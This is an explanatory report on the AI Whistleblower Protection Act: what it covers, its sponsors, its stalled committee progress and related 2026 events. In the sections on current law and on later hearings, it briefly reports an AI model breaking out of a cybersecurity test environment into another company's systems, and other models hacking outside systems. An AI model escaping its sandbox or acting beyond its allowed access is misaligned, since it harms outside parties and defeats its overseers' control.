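# The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress: Sponsors, House Companion and Progress

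## What the bill would do and the steps it must pass

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill that neither chamber of the United States Congress has passed as of early December 2026. The Senate version, S. 1792, has been in the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (the HELP Committee) since May 15, 2025, and will lapse on January 3, 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then.

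The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bar employers from punishing workers who report weak security around advanced AI systems, breaches of federal law involving AI, or serious AI dangers that the employer has failed to address. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with five cosponsors, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu lead its House companion, H.R. 3460. Congress has passed similar protections for other sectors. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

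### The gap in current law

No single federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Each law covers a particular industry or kind of wrongdoing, and none is specific to the tech industry, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a fact sheet from the U.S. House of Representatives' whistleblower office. The best-known law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, applies to most federal civil servants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), so it does not protect an engineer at an AI company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if they report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

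Many of the dangers that worry people inside AI companies don't involve breaking the law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a recent case in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected them. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, though Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects warnings about danger only where the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

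### How the issue reached Congress

The problem became public in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws did little to protect them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

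Grassley became involved through a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers had filed with the SEC. On July 1, the whistleblowers wrote to the agency's chair about the company's agreements, which allegedly required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. Grassley's office obtained the letter and gave a copy to the Associated Press, whose story ABC News ran as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reported that five senators sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, questions about safety on July 22.

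Grassley (2024) followed with a letter to Altman on August 1. He asked for the revised agreements, records of every employee request since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and a list of SEC investigations into the company. OpenAI had said in July that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). That change applied only to OpenAI, which could reverse it. Grassley introduced the Act nine and a half months after his letter.

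### What S. 1792 protects

The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), has three sections. It protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation", so its scope depends largely on how it defines those terms.

The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging" AI technology by theft or other means. Technology is emerging if it matches or exceeds the state of the art at the time of the lapse. An engineer who discovers that an intruder could copy the company's newest model would therefore be protected for reporting it. Reporting the same flaw in the security of a model several years old might not be protected.

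An AI violation can be a breach of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI. It can also be a failure "to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law is broken. The phrase about danger comes from the 1989 law for federal employees, so courts have three decades of cases to draw on. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, call the phrase about responding unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They fear that a worker would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, while the employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

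That worry is serious, but another part of the bill reduces it. A worker needs only to "reasonably believe" that the conduct amounts to an AI violation, so someone who honestly and sensibly misjudges the company's response should not lose protection. But the bill never defines an appropriate response, so the meaning would have to be settled in early cases, and the people who brought them would bear the burden.

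The Act covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Its definition of an employer includes almost anyone in commerce who pays such a person for work, so it would apply to a hospital or bank that uses AI as well as a company that builds it. The Act does not cover some well-placed witnesses. Gitau and colleagues give the example of a researcher at an independent testing organization that evaluates a developer's model under an unpaid partnership. That researcher would probably have no claim against the developer, because the developer does not employ or pay them.

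Protection also depends on who receives the report. A worker may report outside the company to the appropriate regulatory official, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. A worker may also report internally to a supervisor or a colleague who the worker reasonably believes has authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. The bill also protects taking part in an official investigation that results from such a report. It does not include the press or the public among the listed recipients. Gitau and colleagues write that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be new in American law, but the House fact sheet describes some federal statutes as protecting public disclosures. For federal employees, protection for such disclosures depends on the kind of information.

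The bill would bar an employer from dismissing, demoting, suspending, threatening, blacklisting, harassing or otherwise discriminating against a worker for making a qualifying report, even after the job has ended. No contract could waive these rights. An employer could not enforce an agreement that requires the worker to go through arbitration, a private alternative to court, before seeking relief under the Act.

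The Act would solve part of the problem raised by the events of 2024. A confidentiality agreement could no longer strip a former OpenAI employee of protection for writing to Congress. But the Act would not stop companies from asking for such agreements, and Gitau and colleagues argue that people unsure of their rights may keep quiet even when a court would not enforce what they signed. The Act also would not protect a former employee who, like Kokotajlo, wanted to be free to criticize the company in public.

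### Where a complaint would go

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. The bill does not name an office, but the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, would almost certainly handle the complaints. According to OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection*, the agency already handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. One of them is the airline whistleblower law of 2000, known as AIR21, and S. 1792 adopts that law's procedure and burdens of proof in full. The railroad safety law does the same, according to a Labor Department rule on GovInfo.

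eCFR's *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003), the federal regulations for airline cases, gives a worker 90 days from the retaliation to file a complaint. S. 1792 sets no other deadline for the complaint, so the 90 days would presumably carry over. Railroad workers get 180 days. The bill allows much longer for lawsuits, with a limit of six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the key facts, and an outer limit of ten years. Those limits don't help a worker who never filed the complaint required before a lawsuit.

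OSHA then checks whether the worker made a protected report, the employer knew of or suspected it, the employer acted against the worker, and the circumstances suggest that the report was a "contributing factor" in that action. Close timing between the report and the action is normally enough to suggest this. The report need not be the main reason for the action. The employer can still win, but only if it shows by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have done the same without the report.

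In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with it. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a similar dispute over a qualifying report under the Act, the timing would initially count in the worker's favour, and the company would bear the burden of proving its own account.

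Under the rules, OSHA has 60 days to issue findings. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, it can order the worker's reinstatement. The order takes effect immediately, even if the employer objects, unless the employer shows that the worker is a security risk. Either side has 30 days to object and request a fresh hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge. Appeals go to the department's Administrative Review Board (OSHA, 2015). A worker who does not object in time to unfavorable findings is bound by them.

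If the Secretary has issued no final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not caused the delay in bad faith, the worker may sue in federal district court and have a jury decide. This option is important because few hard-fought cases could get through the administrative process in six months. A worker who wins by either route gets the job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay with interest, and compensatory damages that include legal costs. Unlike the SEC's program, the Act offers no reward for the report itself. It also imposes no fine on the employer.

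### An example

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI developer earns a salary of $240,000 a year and has company shares that vest at $200,000 a year. She finds that outsiders can trick the company's model, which water utilities use, into sending unsafe commands to pumps. No law forbids selling the model with this flaw. Her supervisor tells her that the next version, due in six months, will fix it. She describes the flaw to the staff of a Senate committee. The company finds out and fires her on March 1.

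Current federal law gives her no obvious claim. The Act would protect her message to the committee if she reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that a six-month wait was not an appropriate response. The company's lawyers would challenge the second belief by arguing that the company had scheduled a fix.

She files her complaint on April 1, well within the 90-day limit. The company tells OSHA that it was cutting her team anyway. By September 28, 180 days later, the Labor Department has not reached a final decision, and she sues. A jury finds for her 18 months after her dismissal. Her lost salary is $360,000, which the Act doubles to $720,000. Adding $250,000 in legal costs, the company owes her $970,000 before interest, and it has to take her back.

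Her shares are harder to value. Over the same 18 months, $300,000 worth would have vested. The bill refers only to "back pay", and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested. If the court treats the shares as back pay, they add $600,000 to the award. If it does not, she might recover $300,000 as damages, or nothing. This uncertainty is large for the industry because equity can be a major part of pay. It makes up 44 to 57 percent of an Anthropic engineer's pay, according to self-reported figures cited by Gitau and colleagues.

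The Act would not have covered her if she had gone only to a newspaper. If she had gone to a newspaper as well as making a disclosure the Act protects, the company could have tried to prove that it would have dismissed her for the newspaper story alone.

### From introduction to signature

After a member introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee that deals with its subject. S. 1792 was introduced and referred on the same day. The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never get a markup. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, still listed the bill at the committee stage in July 2026 and showed no committee activity on it.

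A bill needs a simple majority to pass the Senate, but debate has to end before the vote. Senate rules let debate continue until three-fifths of all senators, normally 60 of 100, vote to end it, a step called cloture. This means 41 senators can block a bill that the other 59 support. After a cloture motion, senators wait two days to vote and may then debate for up to 30 more hours. Opponents can force this process twice, once on taking up the bill and once on the bill itself. The Senate can instead pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, even one still in committee, if no senator objects.

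The House has no equivalent of the 60-vote rule. Its leaders can bring up a bill under terms that the Rules Committee sets, in which case it needs a simple majority to pass, or they can use a faster procedure that requires two-thirds. Both chambers must approve identical text, so if the House passed a version of H.R. 3460 that differed from the Senate's bill, the two would have to settle the differences and vote again. Congress can also skip separate votes on the Act by putting its text into a larger bill.

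The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. If he does nothing, the bill becomes law if Congress is in session but dies if Congress has adjourned for good. Both chambers would have to finish work on the Act before the 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027, though the President could sign it a few days later. Otherwise the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, with a new number and a new list of cosponsors, and wait for a committee to take it up.

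## Who sponsors the bill in the Senate and the House

Seven senators and eight representatives had sponsored or cosponsored the Act by mid-2026. Ten are Democrats and five are Republicans. Six of the senators introduced the Senate bill, S. 1792: Republicans Chuck Grassley of Iowa, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri, and Democrats Chris Coons of Delaware, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Brian Schatz of Hawaii.

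The seventh senator on the bill, Michigan Democrat Elissa Slotkin, became a cosponsor on October 8, 2025, according to the Congressional Record index entry *Slotkin, Elissa (a Senator from Michigan)*. The printed bill names five cosponsors and newer lists have six because she joined later. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 listed the same seven senators in May 2026. In June, Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792* still listed six cosponsors and showed 258 days since the last one joined.

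| Senator | Party and state | Signed on | On Judiciary | On HELP | Senate term ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Grassley (sponsor) | R, Iowa | May 15, 2025 | Yes (chair) | No | January 2029 |
| Marsha Blackburn | R, Tennessee | May 15, 2025 | Yes | No | January 2031 |
| Josh Hawley | R, Missouri | May 15, 2025 | Yes | Yes | January 2031 |
| Chris Coons | D, Delaware | May 15, 2025 | Yes | No | January 2027 |
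| Amy Klobuchar | D, Minnesota | May 15, 2025 | Yes | No | January 2031 |
| Brian Schatz | D, Hawaii | May 15, 2025 | No | No | January 2029 |
| Elissa Slotkin | D, Michigan | October 8, 2025 | No | No | January 2031 |

### Grassley's record and reasons

Senator Chuck Grassley has served in Congress for 51 years and has worked on whistleblower law since the 1980s. He is best known for the 1986 amendments to the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep a share of the money recovered. The law has brought in about $85 billion since 1986, according to his office's *Grassley Celebrates National Whistleblower Appreciation Day* (2026). Whistleblowers helped the government recover $5.3 billion under it in fiscal year 2025.

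The 1986 amendments also entitled workers to reinstatement and double back pay if their employer punished them for exposing fraud. S. 1792 offers the same two remedies but no reward. Rewards under the False Claims Act come from money the government recovers, and it usually recovers none from a warning about a dangerous or poorly guarded model.

Grassley co-founded and co-chairs the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus. Much of his work on whistleblowing involves individual cases. In a July 2026 speech he took credit for the Treasury Department promotions of two tax agency whistleblowers, Gary Shapley and Joseph Ziegler, and for ending a seven-year ordeal for three Customs and Border Protection employees. He also said he had helped at least ten FBI officials settle with the government. All of these were federal employees, as Grassley has said most of the whistleblowers he deals with are,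 so the Act would extend his work further into the private sector.

Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, explained his support for the bill in a 2025 interview, which the committee published as *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During “A Starting Point” Interview*. He said AI whistleblowers had come to him wanting to expose things that "aren't right". He objected to nondisclosure agreements that keep them from talking to Congress, and called the agreements a violation of free speech.

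Grassley also answered fellow Republicans' possible worry that the bill would burden business. He said he believes in free enterprise and sees the government as its legitimate referee. He also said the bill would not upend nondisclosure agreements or end a company's right to confidentiality, which is a fair description of the text.

Grassley's standing on whistleblower issues has not been enough to advance S. 1792. In 2026 the Senate did pass another of his whistleblower bills, which would strengthen protections for employees of federal contractors. He worked on that bill with Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, which handles federal contracting. In the July speech, Grassley listed the AI bill only among those he had introduced.

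### The other senators

Senator Chris Coons said in his office's release, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), that he had long been concerned about how much more technology companies know about the harms of their products than regulators and independent researchers do. The release connects the Act to his Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill that would require social media companies to open their data to outside researchers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would address the same problem by protecting employees who take information to the authorities.

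Schatz's reason was that AI is developing at "breakneck speed" and the public needs to know about the risks. His earlier work on AI includes a bill with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, to require labels on AI-generated content.

*Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, quotes Grassley, Coons and Schatz but not Blackburn, Hawley or Klobuchar. The records of those last three senators suggest why the bill might appeal to them, but don't prove a motive.

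Blackburn was the senior Republican on the Senate subcommittee that heard from Frances Haugen in October 2021. Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers. Her documents led Blackburn and the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, to write the Kids Online Safety Act.

In April 2025, five weeks before S. 1792 was introduced, Hawley chaired a hearing at which Sarah Wynn-Williams, another former Facebook employee, testified about the company's dealings with China. An arbitrator had ordered her to stop promoting her memoir about the company. Hawley's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make large employers report each quarter on layoffs and hiring connected to AI, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. The Senate sent that bill to the HELP Committee too.

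Klobuchar had worked with Coons and Blackburn on the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness. She has also sponsored legislation to have the federal Election Assistance Commission write guidelines on the risks of AI in running elections. Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, cosponsored such a bill on the same day she joined S. 1792.

### The House companion

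Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 3460 on May 15, 2025, the same day as the Senate bill. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was the only original cosponsor. The two had led the House's bipartisan task force on AI in the previous Congress. Both have technical training, which is rare in Congress. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and founded a video game company, and Lieu studied computer science.

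Obernolte's stated reason differs in emphasis from Grassley's. He said that protecting people who report AI security vulnerabilities goes beyond workplace fairness because "it's a matter of national security". He also spoke of AI embedded in infrastructure and the need to hear early from people who identify threats. His reasoning fits the bill's language on theft by foreign entities better than its language on ignored dangers to public health.

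Representative Ted Lieu did not contribute a statement to Grassley's announcement. He has since put whistleblower protections into a wider bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, which he and Obernolte introduced on April 27, 2026. It draws on the task force's recommendations and combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to his office's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Lieu told CNBC that the package "is not designed to be controversial" (*AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*). Obernolte also has a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which incorporates other bills by both men, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

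The versions of H.R. 3460 and S. 1792 printed by the U.S. Congress match word for word, from the definitions to the ban on waivers. Either chamber could therefore pass the other's bill unchanged, though an amendment in one chamber would make the texts differ.

Six more representatives joined after introduction. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, signed on June 5, 2025, followed by two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey on August 8 and Eugene Vindman of Virginia on October 17, according to the U.S. Congress. By March 2026, BillTrack50 also listed Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Josh Harder and Mike Levin of California. These additions brought the total to seven cosponsors, one Republican and six Democrats. The American Institute of Physics's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025* lists the same totals.

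Two of the later sponsors have backgrounds relevant to the bill. Moolenaar chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, whose concerns include the theft of American technology. Vindman was a lawyer at the National Security Council when he raised concerns about President Trump's 2019 call with Ukraine's president, and the Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2022 that administration officials had retaliated against him.

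### Committee seats

Few of the sponsors sit on the committees that control the bills. Five of the six original Senate sponsors sit on the Judiciary Committee, which Grassley chairs, but S. 1792 went to the HELP Committee because it regulates employment and gives the Labor Department new duties. Grassley could have scheduled the markup himself if the bill had gone to Judiciary. He can still hold hearings there on AI whistleblowers, but he cannot hold a committee vote on the bill.

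In June 2026, Legisletter counted one cosponsor, Hawley, among the HELP Committee's 23 members, and none of the committee's Democrats had signed on. Hawley can press for a markup and offer the text as an amendment to a related bill, but the chair, Bill Cassidy, decides what the committee considers. Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, has not cosponsored the bill.

The bill is in a weaker position in the House, where H.R. 3460 was referred to the Committee on Education and Workforce and none of its eight sponsors sits on that committee. Obernolte sits on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology, and Lieu sits on Judiciary. Those seats give them influence over AI policy in general, which may be one reason both have also worked on broader AI bills.

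### Endorsements at introduction

Six organizations endorsed the Act when it was introduced. Three of them, the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and The Anti-Fraud Coalition, work mainly on whistleblowing. The other three, the Center for AI Policy, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, work on AI policy.

Jacklyn DeMar of The Anti-Fraud Coalition stressed that insiders can protect investors as well as ensure proper safety protocols. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the federal government needs accurate information about dangers to health and safety, and that people should be able to provide it without giving up their careers. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said the engineers closest to a system are the first to notice its flaws.

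No AI developer was among the endorsers. Later support also came from advocacy groups, 22 of which wrote to Cassidy in favour of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The only organization Legisletter lists as lobbying on S. 1792 is BSA, a software trade association, with eight filings. Groups don't have to state their position on a bill in federal lobbying reports, so the filings are evidence only of industry interest.

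### A small coalition that has tilted toward Democrats

Three senators and one representative from each party sponsored the bill on the day it was introduced. Since then, six Democrats and one House Republican have joined them.

The sponsors' tilt toward Democrats is a problem because Republicans control both chambers in this Congress and ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes. Republicans began the Congress with 53 Senate seats. On those numbers, the bill would need 13 Republican votes even if every Democrat voted to end debate, and three Republican senators have sponsored it.

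The low number of cosponsors doesn't necessarily mean the bill lacks support. Cosponsoring is a public signal that commits nobody to a vote, and members who never sign a bill often support it on the floor. To get a bill out of committee, the support of the people who run the committee matters more than the number of cosponsors. The Raise the Wage Act had 169 cosponsors and had not moved beyond the House Committee on Education and Workforce, according to Legisletter. The Modern Worker Empowerment Act, sent to the same committee, had 23 and reached the House calendar in February 2026, which means the committee had approved it. Its sponsor, Kevin Kiley of California, sat on the committee, and its aim of making it easier to classify workers as independent contractors was a Republican priority.

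The mix of sponsors shows that the idea appeals to people who disagree about AI regulation. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. Obernolte favoured it, while Hawley opposed it and Blackburn led the amendment that removed it from a budget bill. All three sponsor the Act, which says nothing about state AI laws and so does not force them to settle that dispute. Their agreement on whistleblowers is narrow, and it is weak evidence of how other Republicans would vote, because Hawley and Blackburn were already among the party's more persistent critics of large technology companies and Grassley, the third Republican sponsor in the Senate, was its leading advocate for whistleblowers.

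### The sponsors after the 2026 elections

Four of the seven senators were not up for election in 2026 and continue into the next Congress. Grassley's and Schatz's terms run until January 2029, and Hawley's and Slotkin's run until January 2031. Coons's term ends with the current Congress, so he needed to win re-election in Delaware in November to return.

Blackburn and Klobuchar both entered the 2026 races for governor of their states with four years left in their Senate terms. Each would give up her seat only if she won. New governors in Tennessee and Minnesota take office after January 3, when the current bill lapses, so neither race would force a cosponsor out before then. A Blackburn victory would matter more to a reintroduced bill, because it would remove one of only three Republican sponsors in the Senate, though her successor could choose to sign on.

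All eight House sponsors' seats were on the ballot, like every House seat. Obernolte and Lieu matter most because a new companion bill would need a lead sponsor and, to remain bipartisan, a partner from the other party. In the Senate, Grassley, who turned 93 in September 2026, has a term that covers the whole next Congress and could reintroduce the bill in its first weeks.

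## What has happened in committee and at hearings

Neither committee responsible for the Act has taken recorded action on it since May 15, 2025. Grassley and Obernolte introduced their bills that day, and each chamber sent its version to the committee that handles labor law (U.S. Congress, printed Senate bill; U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 3460*, 2025).

| Step | S. 1792 (Senate) | H.R. 3460 (House) |
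|---|---|---|
| Introduction | May 15, 2025 | May 15, 2025 |
| Referral | May 15, 2025, to HELP | May 15, 2025, to Education and Workforce |
| Hearing on the bill | None | None |
| Markup | None | None |
| Committee report | None | None |
| Floor vote | None | None |

In June 2026, the latest action that the U.S. Congress listed for S. 1792 was still its referral to committee. The entry includes the words "read twice", which refer to a formality that Senate rules require before a bill goes to committee. In May 2026, the record for H.R. 3460 listed only its introduction and referral. No hearing, markup, report or vote on either bill is known to have taken place since then.

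### Why the labor committees have the bill

Under Senate rules, a bill goes to the committee that handles its main subject. The Act mentions AI throughout, but it mainly regulates how employers treat workers, and Congress classifies it under "Labor and Employment". The House also sent its version to its labor committee.

Bill Cassidy chairs HELP, and Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, chairs Education and Workforce. Neither has to explain leaving a bill off the agenda, and most bills fail this way, without a vote.

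The chair's control is especially important for S. 1792 because the bill might have a majority in HELP, but members can't vote on it until the committee takes it up. By Legisletter's count, the committee has 12 Republicans, ten Democrats and one independent, Bernie Sanders. If Hawley voted with Sanders and every Democrat, they would have 12 of the 23 votes, enough to approve the bill without another Republican. Hawley is the only cosponsor on the committee, so the other eleven votes are not assured.

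Members can bypass a committee chair who won't act on a bill, but they seldom do. A majority of a Senate committee can force a meeting by written notice if the chair ignores a request for one. In the House, 218 members can sign a petition to pull a bill out of committee.

### The letter to Cassidy

The 22 groups that wrote to Cassidy in 2025 supported the bill because, they said, insiders, "rather than regulators", have been among the first to warn about AI. They said that much of what insiders had disclosed was dangerous but not yet illegal, and that fear of retaliation could keep others quiet. In the passages that the Senate Judiciary Committee released, the groups ask Congress to protect people who come forward in good faith. Those passages do not mention a date for a hearing or a markup.

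The National Whistleblower Center signed with 21 others:

- **Whistleblower groups:** Government Accountability Project, Psst.org, The Anti-Fraud Coalition and The Signals Network.
- **AI and technology groups:** Encode AI, Center for Humane Technology, Public Knowledge, Americans for Responsible Innovation, The Tech Oversight Project, Center for Democracy & Technology, Secure AI Project, Center for Youth and AI, and Design It For Us Coalition.
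- **Labor, consumer and other groups:** CoFund, Demand Progress, National Consumers League, National Decency Coalition, National Employment Law Project, NoSo November, Working Partnerships USA and Young People's Alliance.

Five of the six organizations that had endorsed the bill at its introduction signed the letter; the Center for AI Policy did not. The National Employment Law Project and Working Partnerships USA were useful additions because they work on labor issues, which Cassidy's committee oversees. No AI developer or employers' association signed, though their support might have had more influence on a Republican chair. Cassidy does not appear to have answered the letter publicly.

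### Hearings where AI insiders testified

Congress has heard from former AI company staff several times, but never at a hearing on the Act. The most relevant hearing took place on September 17, 2024, eight months before the bill was introduced. The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard four witnesses: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Hawley was its senior Republican.

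Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed the company's controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He wanted insiders to be able to take such concerns to the government safely, and Toner also recommended whistleblower protection. The Act's definition of an AI security vulnerability closely fits the lapse Saunders described, so his testimony is good evidence that the problem it addresses is real, though it doesn't show that the hearing produced the bill.

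Two years later, on September 30, Hawley chaired *Rogue AI* (2026), a hearing held by a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. By then, AI companies had disclosed several cases of their models hacking outside systems. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, whose refusal to sign OpenAI's departure agreement had helped start the debate. In his opening statement, which he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he had resigned partly "so I could speak more freely" about the industry.

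Hawley used the hearing to promote a different bill. According to *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Mollenkamp, 2026), he wanted AI companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The witnesses' proposals also went beyond whistleblowing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, wanted developers to be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. The committee that held the hearing had no jurisdiction over S. 1792, so the hearing could not have led directly to a markup of that bill.

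Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic in September 2026, gave widely covered testimony on October 5, but to the New York City Council rather than Congress. The full council sat as a Committee of the Whole for about ten hours and heard 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026). Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, were also on the witness list. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that Coxon told the council that a startup habit of breaking things and fixing them later does not work for "the most powerful technology ever built".

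New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin has proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines or penalties that the city recovers from AI companies after reported violations, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The Act would not reward whistleblowers. Chen (2026) reported in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* that Menin also invited current employees to come forward, on the record or confidentially.

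The Act would probably not protect someone who accepted that invitation, because its list of recipients includes Congress and enforcement agencies but not city councils. New York's labor law would protect an employee in the state better, because it covers warnings to elected local bodies about substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

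OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang at the start of October 2026. On October 9, the company said a "thorough investigation" had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company was responding to a letter the researchers had sent its leadership and then posted online.

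The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders and say they don't believe they dealt with outside parties beyond what their jobs required. Koch and two other whistleblower advocates give the researchers' individual accounts in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). Korbak had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes.

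Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The timing made the dismissals more damaging for OpenAI because it makes the company's conduct look inconsistent, but it does not settle whether the researchers broke a legitimate confidentiality rule. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. That setting would make it hard to establish what they discussed.

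On October 29, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers wanted OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place. They set a November 13 deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions.

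The letter also said that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the lawmakers, who cited *The New York Times*, the executives replied that they needed quick tests to keep model releases on schedule. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31 without mentioning those warnings.

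The Act covers internal reports, so it would protect the pair who warned executives if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. It would probably not protect the three researchers for talking to an outside evaluator, because the Act does not list evaluators among those who can receive protected reports. The researchers could still have a claim if they had also raised a qualifying concern inside OpenAI and could show that it contributed to their dismissal. Under the bill as written, a company could promise regulators that it will cooperate with auditors and still dismiss an employee for telling an auditor too much.

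Nothing in the public record suggests that the dismissals or the letter advanced either bill. Casar and his colleagues belong to the minority party, which cannot schedule a markup, and they addressed their demands to OpenAI rather than the House labor committee.

### Objections and competing priorities

No member of Congress appears to have opposed the Act publicly, and neither chair has given a reason for not taking it up. Most of the documented criticism comes from supporters of the Act. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal available but identify three significant gaps, which they say Congress could close with tools from existing whistleblower laws. They compare it with the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank acts, which Congress passed only after financial scandals and which took years of adjustment.

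Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts applying the "substantial and specific danger" standard to federal employees have not required a looming catastrophe before someone may speak up. Because those cases concern government workers, they offer less guidance on technical forecasts like those an AI researcher would make, and a skeptic might worry that the standard is too vague for private business. Grassley answered concerns about business by saying that companies would keep their right to confidentiality, but he did so in an interview rather than in a debate with an opponent.

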